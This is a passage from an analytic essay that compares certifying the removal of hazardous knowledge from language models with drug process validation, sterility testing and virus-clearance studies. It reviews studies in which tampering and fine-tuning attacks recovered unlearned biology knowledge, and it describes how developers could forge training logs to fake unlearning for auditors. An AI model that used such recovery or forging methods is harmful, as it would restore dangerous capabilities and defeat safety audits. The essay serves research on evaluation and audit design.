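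A positive control has to resemble the contaminant. *Sterility Tests* limits control strains to five generations of cultures from the original stock, presumably because microbes change as laboratories keep them. Planted facts may not resemble knowledge from original training. When Deeb and Roger removed the invented birth years by ordinary unlearning, without forcing them to stay in the weights, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 per cent. The same methods had failed on knowledge from original training. A certifier who used only planted facts could therefore misjudge the test. A better control might be to suppress something harmless that the model learned in its original training, such as the dates of historical events.

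Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained 64 unlearned versions of a Llama-3-8B model with eight methods, added one model released by other researchers, and tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from each with 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or activations. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly and the quality of long answers on a separate test of general ability.

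| Unlearning method | Asked directly | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

A model treated with representation rerouting would have passed both the plain exam and the prompt attacks, but tampering restored most of its lost score. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, did so best, but the model had trouble producing fluent text. For every method that kept the model useful, the researchers recovered more than 30 percentage points with at most 16 weight updates of further training. Some of the training material was biology papers, so a little of the gain may have been new learning, but the model could not have learned much from 128 examples or fewer.

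The verdict on RMU depends heavily on the test. It brought models close to chance on the exam and held up well under Diamant and colleagues' prompts, and the probe found little. But Che and colleagues more than doubled its score by tampering. These results are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different versions of the method and Goel and colleagues tested knowledge of invented authors instead of biology. Still, a certifier with only the exam, prompt and probe results would probably have been too confident.

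A recovery test can also give a false pass. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Their design also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it does not suit a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Much of what makes a model dangerous may be skill of that kind.

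Small question sets also limit precision. Each part of Deeb and Roger's question sets had 157 questions, and with two runs the margin of error was about 5.5 percentage points either way. That is too wide for a specification that accepts 28 per cent and rejects 30. More questions would narrow the margin, if someone could write enough unrelated ones.

### From exam scores to work in a laboratory

All these tests concern what a model knows or can be made to produce, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do with the help of such models. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled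 producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group with only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Leading models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, so one would have expected much more help from the scores alone.

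Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

But the models in the trial may still have helped. Among people who used them, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of those who did not, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people who used the models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

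As a release test, the trial would have passed the models, because it found no significant difference on its main outcome. It would probably have passed much more helpful models too. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with the much lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80 per cent chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. The trial also had no positive control, such as a third group with a human tutor, to show whether good help could raise the success rate at all in eight weeks. If a tutor could not raise it, a certifier could learn very little from the fact that language models did not.

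A sterility test also delays release by two weeks, so the time needed for the trial is less of an obstacle than it seems. However, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the researchers gave them to the volunteers, so the result does not apply to any single product. A certifier would have to freeze the model and repeat the trial for each new release. Most of the volunteers were undergraduates, and the researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because later models, better tools and more practised users could change it.

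Such trials would be more useful as occasional checks on the cheaper tests. Researchers could run them using models with different exam scores and see whether people with the higher-scoring models succeed more often. This trial could not show that because the volunteers could switch between models.

### A detection limit for a stated effort

A sterility test can miss species that do not grow in the standard media, but microbes do not adapt to the test procedure. In contrast, people who want to recover hazardous knowledge from a model can see which methods the certifier used, choose a different one and keep trying for months.

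The sensitivity of a growth medium can be given as a number of cells, but a recovery test has a detection limit only for a stated effort. A certificate might record that four specialists with full access to the weights spent six weeks and 1,000 hours of computing time, and could not raise the exam score above 30 per cent. That result would not rule out a higher score with 10,000 hours. Deeb and Roger showed how much effort matters when they tested RepNoise, a method meant to make retraining harder. After searching more widely through the training settings than they had for other methods, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model. A certifier who tried only the usual settings might have passed the model.

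One response is to test with more effort than the likely attacker would make. Che and colleagues compare this with designing a building for loads several times greater than it should ever carry. Their fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. This suggests that a developer who plans to keep the weights private could still use fine-tuning attacks to get a cautious estimate of what users might achieve with prompts. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, but would have understated the danger for the other five.

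Drug laboratories get consistent results by fixing every step of a test in advance. But if a certifier published every step of a recovery test, a developer could tune the unlearning to block the attacks in that test and few others. The certifier could instead publish the level of effort and the results on the positive controls, and keep some of the attacks secret. Another laboratory could not repeat the test exactly, but it could try its own attacks on the same controls and see whether they recovered more knowledge.

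## Validating the removal process

A language model can still contain knowledge that its developer meant to remove even if an exam, a set of prompt attacks and a probe all fail to find it. Drug companies have a similar problem with contaminants such as viruses, which may be present in a batch at levels too low for a test to detect, so they rely heavily on evidence about the process that made the batch.

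### The three stages of process validation

FDA divides process validation into process design, process qualification and continued process verification.

During process design, a company's engineers work out how to make the product at commercial scale. They experiment in a laboratory or small pilot plant, often varying several settings at once to learn which ones affect the product and whether they interact. For example, a tablet press force that suits dry powder might be too high for moist powder. The company uses the results to justify an allowed range for each critical process parameter, and writes these ranges into the production records that operators will follow. FDA treats criticality as a matter of degree rather than sorting parameters into critical and non-critical, and expects tighter control where the risk is higher. The company also has to understand how well its small-scale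 experiments represent the full-scale process.

Process qualification begins with checks that the building and equipment work as intended. Performance qualification follows, in which the staff who will routinely run the process make full-scale batches under normal conditions and sample them more heavily than they will in routine production. Before they start, the relevant departments and the company's quality unit must approve a written protocol. It sets out the manufacturing conditions, tests, sampling plan, statistical methods and acceptance criteria, so nobody can choose limits afterwards to fit the results. It also specifies how staff will handle deviations, and they may not leave out data without a documented scientific reason. The final report must state clearly whether the process met the protocol's conditions.

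Continued process verification lasts as long as the company makes the product. Staff collect data on incoming materials, process settings and finished batches, and look for trends. Suppose the average paracetamol content of a 500 mg tablet falls to 490 mg over 20 batches. Every batch still meets the lower limit of 475 mg, but something has probably changed. The FDA wants companies to detect such drift without overreacting to single results. Before changing the process, a company must write down its reasons and get the quality unit's approval. It may also have to repeat some of the design and qualification work.

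### Process control where tests fall short

FDA expects some monitoring of every process, but it says special attention to operating limits and monitoring is "essential" in two situations. One is when limits on sampling or detection make an attribute hard to measure, as in FDA's examples of viral clearance and microbial contamination. The other is when nobody can characterise the product well enough to identify clear quality attributes. Both apply to a language model, because exams can miss suppressed knowledge and there is no agreed list of attributes that would together make a model safe from misuse.

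This is a good reason to give process evidence more weight for a model than for a tablet, but it does not solve the measurement problem. Companies know that a step removes viruses because they have measured its effect in virus-clearance studies. To learn which settings of an unlearning method work best, a developer would have to compare them using the same imperfect exams and recovery tests that make the release decision difficult.

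A developer can afford to train a small model twice, once with the hazardous material and once without it. The second version is the comparison model that is missing for a large model. The certifier would then have to decide how far the small-scale result applies to the large model.

### The revision of Annex 15

The European counterpart to FDA's guidance is Annex 15 of the EU's GMP guide, which covers qualification and validation. Annex 15 is currently optional for companies that make active substances, the ingredients that give medicines their effect. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) proposes making it mandatory for them.

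The proposal follows from the nitrosamine contamination of valsartan and related medicines. A 2020 review concluded that one cause was insufficient knowledge of the process and product during development. Inspectors also found that makers of the active substances had investigated quality problems inadequately. The revision would require these companies to investigate any result that failed a predefined acceptance criterion, and would give them more control over validation work they contract out. The revised annex would also draw attention to validating the recovery of materials and solvents.

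Consultation on the concept paper closed on 9 April 2026. In July, PIC/S (2026), an international scheme of medicines inspectorates that shares the guide with the EU, announced a revised timetable. The draft annex is due in December 2026. EMA plans to take comments on it until March 2027, and the European Commission would publish the final text in April 2028.

The sartan contamination arose in the active substance, before it was made into tablets. A language model can have a similar problem if its developer starts from another company's model or buys a ready-made collection of text. The developer's own records would not cover anything that went wrong earlier, so the certifier would also need the supplier's records.

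### A removal pipeline written as a process

A removal pipeline could have up to four steps. The developer filters the data, trains the model, applies an unlearning method and possibly distils the result. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The table lists parameters and records that a certifier might ask for at each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code.

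| Step | Parameters to fix | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hazardous topics; search terms; classifier version; score above which the filter removes text | Sources of the data; what the filter removed; error rates on labelled documents; fingerprint of the final dataset |
| Train | Model size; amount of text; learning rate; batch size | Starting weights; order of the data; software version; checkpoints; interruptions |
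| Unlearn | Method; forget and retain sets; layers changed; number of updates | Weights before and after; scores on hazardous and neighbouring topics |
| Distil | Teacher; student's starting weights; text used; rule for stopping | Fingerprints of both models; results of recovery tests |

The developer would have to write the acceptance criteria before the main training run. The protocol might require the filter to catch 99 per cent of a set of labelled hazardous documents. If the filter caught 97 per cent and the developer trained the model anyway, that would be a deviation, and someone would have to investigate its effect even if the finished model did well on the exam.

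The filter could provide trend data, because developers keep collecting new text. Suppose it usually removes 8 per cent of documents but only 5 per cent of the latest collection. The new sources may contain less biology, or a lot of material in a language that the search terms do not cover. The later steps would provide less trend data, since a developer may train only one large model with a given pipeline.

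Published information would not be enough to complete even the first row of the table. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering hazardous text from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

### A filter that catches 99 per cent

Suppose a training collection of 500 million documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones, and the filter catches 99 per cent of them. The model will train on the remaining 1,000. There is no established limit for how many hazardous documents are acceptable.

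Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give some reason to think that 1,000 documents might do little damage. They tried to teach filtered models hazardous biology with 24,453 documents, and the models still resisted. But their models were fairly small, and a more capable one might learn more from each document. The damage also depends on which documents the filter misses, because a thousand popular articles about epidemics are probably harmless but a single detailed protocol might not be.

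Hazardous passages can also sit inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Its English training documents occasionally contained short pieces of French, and researchers could get it to produce basic French. A filter that judges whole documents would have to discard many useful pages to catch such fragments.

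The developer would also find it hard to confirm the 99 per cent figure. If the filter caught all of 300 hazardous documents chosen at random, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent. But the documents already identified as hazardous are not a random sample, and they are probably easier for a filter to recognise than the rest. Reading a sample of what the filter let through would not help much either. The 1,000 missed documents would make up about 2 in every million, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none.

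A stricter filter would miss fewer hazardous documents but discard more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. At that rate, the filter in the example would discard about 42 million documents to catch 99,000 hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could be highly effective if the developer lowered the cutoff score for removing text and had enough computing power for training. The cutoff is therefore a good candidate for a critical process parameter.

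A developer could look for a justified limit on missed documents by training small models with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hazardous documents left in the data, then running recovery tests on each model. This would relate the number of missed documents to how much hazardous knowledge can be recovered, but the relationship between that knowledge and the probability of harm would still be unknown.

### Evidence from filtering

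O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data with text related to biological threats removed. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two listed terms. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder version used a trained classifier to keep harmless ones in the data for the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

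The researchers noticed that a model could score 46 per cent on the WMDP biology exam by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a format in which the model never saw the options together. In that format, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

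The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Methods applied after training usually failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to redirect its internal response to hazardous text. It performed about as well as filtering when the researchers only asked the model questions, but it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on harmless encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models' scores did not change under the same training.

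O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. One such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They think finding good training text may be the harder part for an attacker, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. They also caution that a better attack might recover more, and that their models were less capable than other public models of similar size.

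Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models could answer 1,000 questions the researchers had prepared from the abstracts of biology papers well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. They point out that a person who can give a model the right document could also read it without the model's help. Even so, a certificate would have to state that it covers only what the weights contain, especially if the product can search the web.

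As an extra step, the researchers added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data, expecting to make the facts harder to learn. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with biology in general. A certifier should therefore want evidence for each step of a pipeline, including those that look harmless.

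Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, filtering the training data to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document removal, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on small-scale experiments. But the study used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and commercial models can be far larger than 1.8 billion weights.

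*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training, alternating ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent. The resulting model, with 1 billion weights, needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only on filtered text to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Recovering the knowledge could therefore take more training than teaching it to a model that had never learned it, which removal alone cannot achieve. An attacker with access to an ordinary model of similar ability could use that instead.

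A developer can also confine the unwanted knowledge to a small group of weights during training and delete those weights before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives the developer two models, and that the complete one could go to trusted users. It also describes a gap in the evidence on Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences with certain viral genomes left out. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes, but nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filtering. An unfiltered comparison model, even a small one, would help answer such questions.

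### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the clearest evidence that two models can behave alike and still differ in what they retain. They trained a small model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a comparison model on English alone. They then trained both the bilingual model and a new model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model until their outputs almost matched its outputs.

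All three models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the model that started from random weights and the English-only model, which learned at about the same rate. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the skills to remove, gave the same pattern. A certifier who tested only the outputs would have had no reason to prefer one model over another, but the process records would have shown which had once learned Korean.

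A developer normally has no perfectly clean model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues also tried an unlearned one. They applied one of three unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a model with random weights. The student relearned the removed material much more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation worked less well with a teacher treated with RMU, which still got 6.8 per cent of the unwanted problems right and only 62 per cent of the wanted ones.

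Starting again from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed a compromise that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and keeps none of the old weights when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α made the removed knowledge harder to recover but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method resisted recovery of the knowledge as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

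This part of the study resembles a process design experiment. The researchers tried 16 combinations of α and β and found that α had much more effect on both resistance and the compute required, so it would be the parameter to control tightly. The useful range depended on the subject. An α of 0.2 noticeably affected the removal of Korean, but arithmetic needed about 0.55. A developer could not safely apply a range found for one kind of knowledge to another.

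The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a public model, the model became more resistant to relearning the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material. But its general knowledge score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little text, only 0.015 per cent as much as the model's original training data.

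### Whether unlearning belongs to the algorithm or the weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned something. They hold that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm that produced the model.

Their argument starts from the way models train. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change:

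new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

The gradient gives the direction and size of the change for each example. If two examples have gradients of 3 and 5 for a certain weight, their average is 4. Two different examples with gradients of 2 and 6 have the same average and so change the weight by the same amount. A real model has far too many weights for a perfect match to be likely, but large batches give averages that lie close together. Thudi and colleagues show that the chance of a batch's update differing from the typical update by ε or more is at most

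σ² ÷ (b × ε²)

where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary and b is the batch size. Making the batches ten times larger reduces this upper limit to a tenth.

A developer could fake a training log to make it look as if data had been removed. Suppose a company has promised to remove one person's data from a model. For each training step that used the data, it finds a batch without the data that gives nearly the same update, and writes that batch into the log instead. The log now describes a way to reach the same weights without the person's data, but the company hasn't changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, replacing batches that contained a chosen image. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the real ones by only about 0.000001.

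If training could have produced the same weights with or without the data, inspecting the weights cannot show whether the model has unlearned it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only a developer's claim to have used a particular algorithm, and that the algorithm must allow outside scrutiny.

One objection is that users interact with the weights, not the removal procedure. Two identical weight files give the same answers and are equally easy to retrain, whatever their histories. If one could help someone make a weapon, so could the other, and an accurate log of the removal process would not make either safer. History matters more in the privacy cases that Thudi and colleagues had in mind, where a person may have a right to stop a company from using their data.

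The objection is right about what makes a model dangerous. A certificate that equated following the correct procedure with removal could approve a dangerous model, for example if the permitted documents had taught it the same facts. But a certifier cannot read the hazard directly from the weights, and the procedure is useful evidence about what they contain. In the experiment with Korean, the models' weights differed in a way that their histories revealed but their outputs did not. The certifier therefore needs both process records and tests of the actual file.

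*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) is closer to the objection. It accepts that auditors generally cannot check a comparison with a retrained model, and replaces that comparison with a statistical condition on the outputs. This could be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but would be less reassuring for one with public weights, because the formerly bilingual model quickly relearned Korean after its outputs had come to match those of a clean model.

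The forging argument is also weaker for a whole subject than for one image. The mathematics depends on the replacement examples coming from the same source as the originals, and a collection of handwritten digits contains many similar images. A developer who claimed to have removed all hazardous virology would have to imitate its effect with text about other things. However, if a batch of 1,000 documents contains only one hazardous document, that document contributes a thousandth of the average. Leaving it out of the log might change the step by less than an auditor's tolerance, even though thousands of these steps together could teach the subject.

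### Checking that the recorded process was the one run

An auditor could start by repeating parts of the training. Thudi and colleagues describe an existing scheme, proof of learning, in which the developer keeps checkpoints, the data used at each step and the training settings. The auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats the next step and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two will rarely match exactly because computers round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to allow a small difference.

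Repeating a random selection of steps is a good way to find widespread errors. If 1 per cent of the recorded steps are wrong, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 steps out of 100,000 are wrong, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Ten wrong steps might matter little in a model trained on filtered data, but they could matter a great deal after unlearning. When Che and colleagues attacked unlearned models, they restored much of the knowledge with 16 updates or fewer.

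Forged steps are harder to catch because they are designed to fall within the auditor's tolerance. Proof of learning was meant to show that a company had trained its model rather than stolen it, and a thief would have only the finished weights. But a developer faking unlearning has the complete training log and needs to alter only part of it. Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites experiments in which forged batches usually produced larger errors than the normal randomness of training does, and its mathematical analysis also suggests that forging is difficult. Thudi and colleagues accept that some checks may defeat their attack, but they expect people to develop better forgeries.

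The auditor could make forging harder by acting before training starts. The developer would give the auditor a fingerprint of the filtered dataset, and the auditor would supply a random number that determined the order of the documents. Anyone could then work out which documents belonged in each step, so the developer could not choose a convenient batch afterwards. This would not help with a model that had already been trained.

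Cryptography offers a stronger check. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data. It includes defences against two known kinds of forging, one in which the developer controls the random choice of batches and one in which the developer replaces each removed example with a similar one. Such proofs generally take much more computing power than the computation they verify, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

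Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular program, run on particular starting weights and a particular dataset, produced a particular file. The auditor would still have to check that the starting weights were random or came from a model with its own records, and that the fingerprint of the released file matched the one in the proof. The proof would not show that the filter had caught the hazardous documents.

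An auditor might also compare the computing power used in the data centre with the amount the recorded process should have needed. This could expose a second large training run, but probably not a short one. The recovery training by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training of their models, so a developer could hide that much extra training within a 1 per cent error in the accounts.

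## Estimating removal that release tests cannot measure

An auditor with good process records can tell which removal pipeline a developer ran, but not how much knowledge it removed. Companies that make injections, or medicines grown in living cells, measure how effectively their process removes microbes or viruses and then calculate how many remain.

### What a sterility test can miss

A laboratory commonly tests 20 units of a batch for sterility. If a proportion p of the units is contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is

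chance of passing = (1 − p)^20

If 1 per cent of the units are contaminated, the batch passes a 20-unit test with probability 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004), as quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?*, gives the example of a batch of 10,000 units with 0.1 per cent contaminated, which has a 98 per cent chance of passing. Testing more units helps little. According to Prince, in *USP Sterility Test*, doubling the sample to 40 raises the chance of catching that batch from 2 per cent to about 4. The test is dependable only for gross contamination, such as when a tenth of the units are contaminated, which it detects about nine times in ten.

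The accepted standard for an injection sterilised in its final container is no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a unit contains a living microbe. A laboratory would have to test about 3 million units to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a contaminated one at that rate.

### Calculating one survivor in a million

*Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, another chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, therefore treats sterility as a probability that comes from a validated process. For steam sterilisation, the calculation uses the D value, the time needed to kill 90 per cent of the microbes under stated conditions. Manufacturers measure it on unusually heat-resistant bacterial spores.

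Suppose the D value at 121 °C is 1.5 minutes and the cycle lasts 12 minutes. The heat then reduces the number of living spores tenfold eight times. For a unit that starts with 100 spores,

expected survivors = 100 × 10^−8 = 10^−6

After 3 minutes each unit has one survivor on average, and after 12 minutes there is one survivor per million units.

Nobody observes that last figure. Technicians measure the kill rate with shorter cycles, which leave enough living spores to count, and assume that the same rate continues. They can also put packets of a million spores into a full load. After 12 minutes, about 1 packet in 100 should still contain a living spore, which is a rate a laboratory can check.

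The chapter adds a margin of safety by assuming that every microbe on the product is as hard to kill as the test spores, although most die much faster. If the product can withstand the heat, the manufacturer may also run the cycle for 18 minutes, which would leave a one-in-a-million chance of a surviving spore even if the product started with a million. Regulators trust such calculations enough to allow parametric release, in which process records replace the sterility test.

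### Measuring how well a process removes viruses

Antibodies and many other modern medicines come from animal cells, which can carry viruses, and boiling the product to kill them would damage its fragile proteins. EMA's *ICH Q5A(R2) Guideline on viral safety evaluation of biotechnology products* (2023), in effect since June 2024, calls for tests of the cells, the raw materials and the product during manufacture. It also calls for virus-clearance studies, because the tests can miss low levels of virus. If a liquid contains 1,000 virus particles per litre, a 1-millilitre sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

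Virologists carry out the study in a separate laboratory because GMP forbids deliberately bringing viruses into the factory. They build a miniature version of a manufacturing step, such as a filter or a detergent treatment, and match its contact time, temperature and chemical conditions to the real step. They also have to show that it gives a comparable yield and purity. Then they add a large, known amount of virus to the material, run the step and measure how much infectious virus remains. Some virus may lose infectivity from dilution or storage alone, so they run control samples to measure this loss. As a rule, at least two independent experiments must confirm the result.

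The log reduction is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of virus before the step divided by the amount after it. Suppose 1 litre goes into the step with 10 million infectious units per millilitre, and 2 litres come out with 1,000 per millilitre. The total falls from 10 billion to 2 million:

log reduction = log₁₀(10,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000) = 3.7

Comparing only the concentrations would give 4 logs and count dilution as removal. The measurements are also imprecise. If each is accurate to within 0.5 logs, the errors combine to about 0.7 logs, so the true reduction is probably between 3.0 and 4.4 logs.

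If the laboratory finds no virus afterwards, it cannot enter zero in the formula. A 1-millilitre sample would miss virus at a concentration of 3 particles per millilitre about 5 per cent of the time, so a cautious analyst would assume that this concentration remains.

The company adds the log reductions of the steps to get the total for the process. EMA generally considers a step effective if it reproducibly achieves about 4 logs or more. Steps that achieve 1 to 3 logs also count, but the company should normally ignore anything below 1. Adding the logs assumes that virus which survived one step is as vulnerable to the next as fresh virus. This may be untrue if both steps work in a similar way, because clumps of virus, for instance, can resist both heat and several chemicals. EMA therefore recommends two steps with different modes of action where feasible. For example, detergent destroys the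 fatty envelope around some viruses, and a fine filter can catch viruses that have no envelope.

The final calculation gives the number of particles in a dose. In EMA's example, the liquid from the cell culture contains a million virus particles per millilitre, each dose of medicine requires 1,000 millilitres of it, and the process achieves more than 15 logs:

particles per dose = (10^6 × 10^3) ÷ 10^15 = 10^−6

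So the company would expect less than one particle per million doses. No single experiment could demonstrate 15 logs, and the figure is believable only because the company measured several steps separately and had good reason to add the results. EMA cautions that clearance studies "do not by themselves establish safety".

### Choosing which viruses to add

A relevant virus is one that the company has found in its cells or materials, or one of the same species as a likely contaminant. When the laboratory cannot use a relevant virus, perhaps because the virus will not grow in large enough amounts, it can use a specific model virus, a close relative with similar physical and chemical properties. Murine leukaemia virus, for example, stands in for the retroviruses that rodent cells often contain.

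Past contamination has involved agents that nobody suspected, much like the nitrosamines in valsartan. Companies therefore also test their processes against non-specific model viruses, chosen for their varied properties. These tests show how well a process might remove or inactivate an unexpected virus, so they have no required reduction. EMA generally expects companies to test a process against at least three different viruses and prefers ones that are hard to destroy.

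### A proposed study with planted knowledge

A developer could estimate how much knowledge a removal pipeline leaves behind by planting harmless invented facts in the training data and counting how many survive. This is a proposal, and no developer appears to have used such a study to justify releasing a model.

Suppose the developer invents a group of fungi and writes 10,000 facts about them, such as the catalogue number of each species. A computer picks the numbers at random, so a model can know them only from training. Random answers also suit Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably depending on what the answer was. To test this, the developer can easily draw a different catalogue number, but could not change a real fact such as the founding date of the World Health Organization.

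The developer puts the facts into ordinary-looking documents and spreads those documents through the training data. The pipeline has to treat the fungi as a hazardous topic. Whoever sets up the filter and the unlearning should get a description of the topic and a few sample documents, but not the full list of facts, because no developer has a full list of real hazardous facts either.

The study needs three models. The first learns the planted facts and goes through no removal, the second learns from the same data with the pipeline in place, and the third never sees the facts. All three then receive the same recovery training, using extra planted facts that are not among the 10,000. The third model is the negative control, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that such a model ideally does not regain the removed material. The protocol has to fix both the recovery text and the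 amount of training, because *BLUR* (2025) found that retraining brings back more of the removed material when the text overlaps more with it.

If the untreated model recalls 9,000 of the 10,000 facts and the treated model recalls 9, then

log reduction = log₁₀(9,000 ÷ 9) = 3

Chance has a large effect on a count as small as 9. The 95 per cent range for the true count is about 4 to 17, which corresponds to 2.7 to 3.3 logs.

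A model that recalled nothing would not have an infinite log reduction. If it could still recall 3 facts in every 10,000, a test of 10,000 facts would find none about 5 per cent of the time. The developer could therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 3 in 10,000 remain. Since the untreated model knew 90 per cent of the facts, the most the developer could claim is

log₁₀(0.9 ÷ 0.0003) = 3.5

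A claim of 6 logs would need more than 3 million planted facts.

These figures also assume that the facts survive or disappear independently. If the model instead keeps or loses them in groups of 100, the test has only 100 independent results, and finding no survivors would support a claim of about 1.5 logs. A model can also use related facts to work out a missing one. *UIPE* (2025) sets out to test this possibility with ten attributes for each of 12 invented people. Random catalogue numbers avoid the problem only because they are unlike most real knowledge.

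Invented facts resemble non-specific model viruses, and a developer could look for counterparts to the others too.

| Kind of virus | Purpose | Possible counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Measures removal of the actual contaminant | Real hazardous knowledge, in a small model that never leaves the laboratory |
| Specific model | Stands in for a contaminant that is hard to use | Harmless laboratory methods that resemble dangerous ones |
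| Non-specific model | Shows how the process handles the unexpected | Invented facts, an invented language, the rules of an invented game |

Planting real weapons knowledge, even in a small model, would expose staff to it. EMA likewise asks virologists to consider the danger a virus poses to the people who handle it. The harmless laboratory methods would probably give the most useful results, if someone could show that the pipeline affects them the same way it affects dangerous methods.

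### Existing experiments with planted knowledge

Several research teams have planted knowledge in models, though not to calculate a log reduction. The most useful example is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on ordinary web text with extra material inserted, including book passages and biographies generated from templates. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted material from the web text, so they knew how often the models had seen it. For comparison, they trained matching models without the insertions.

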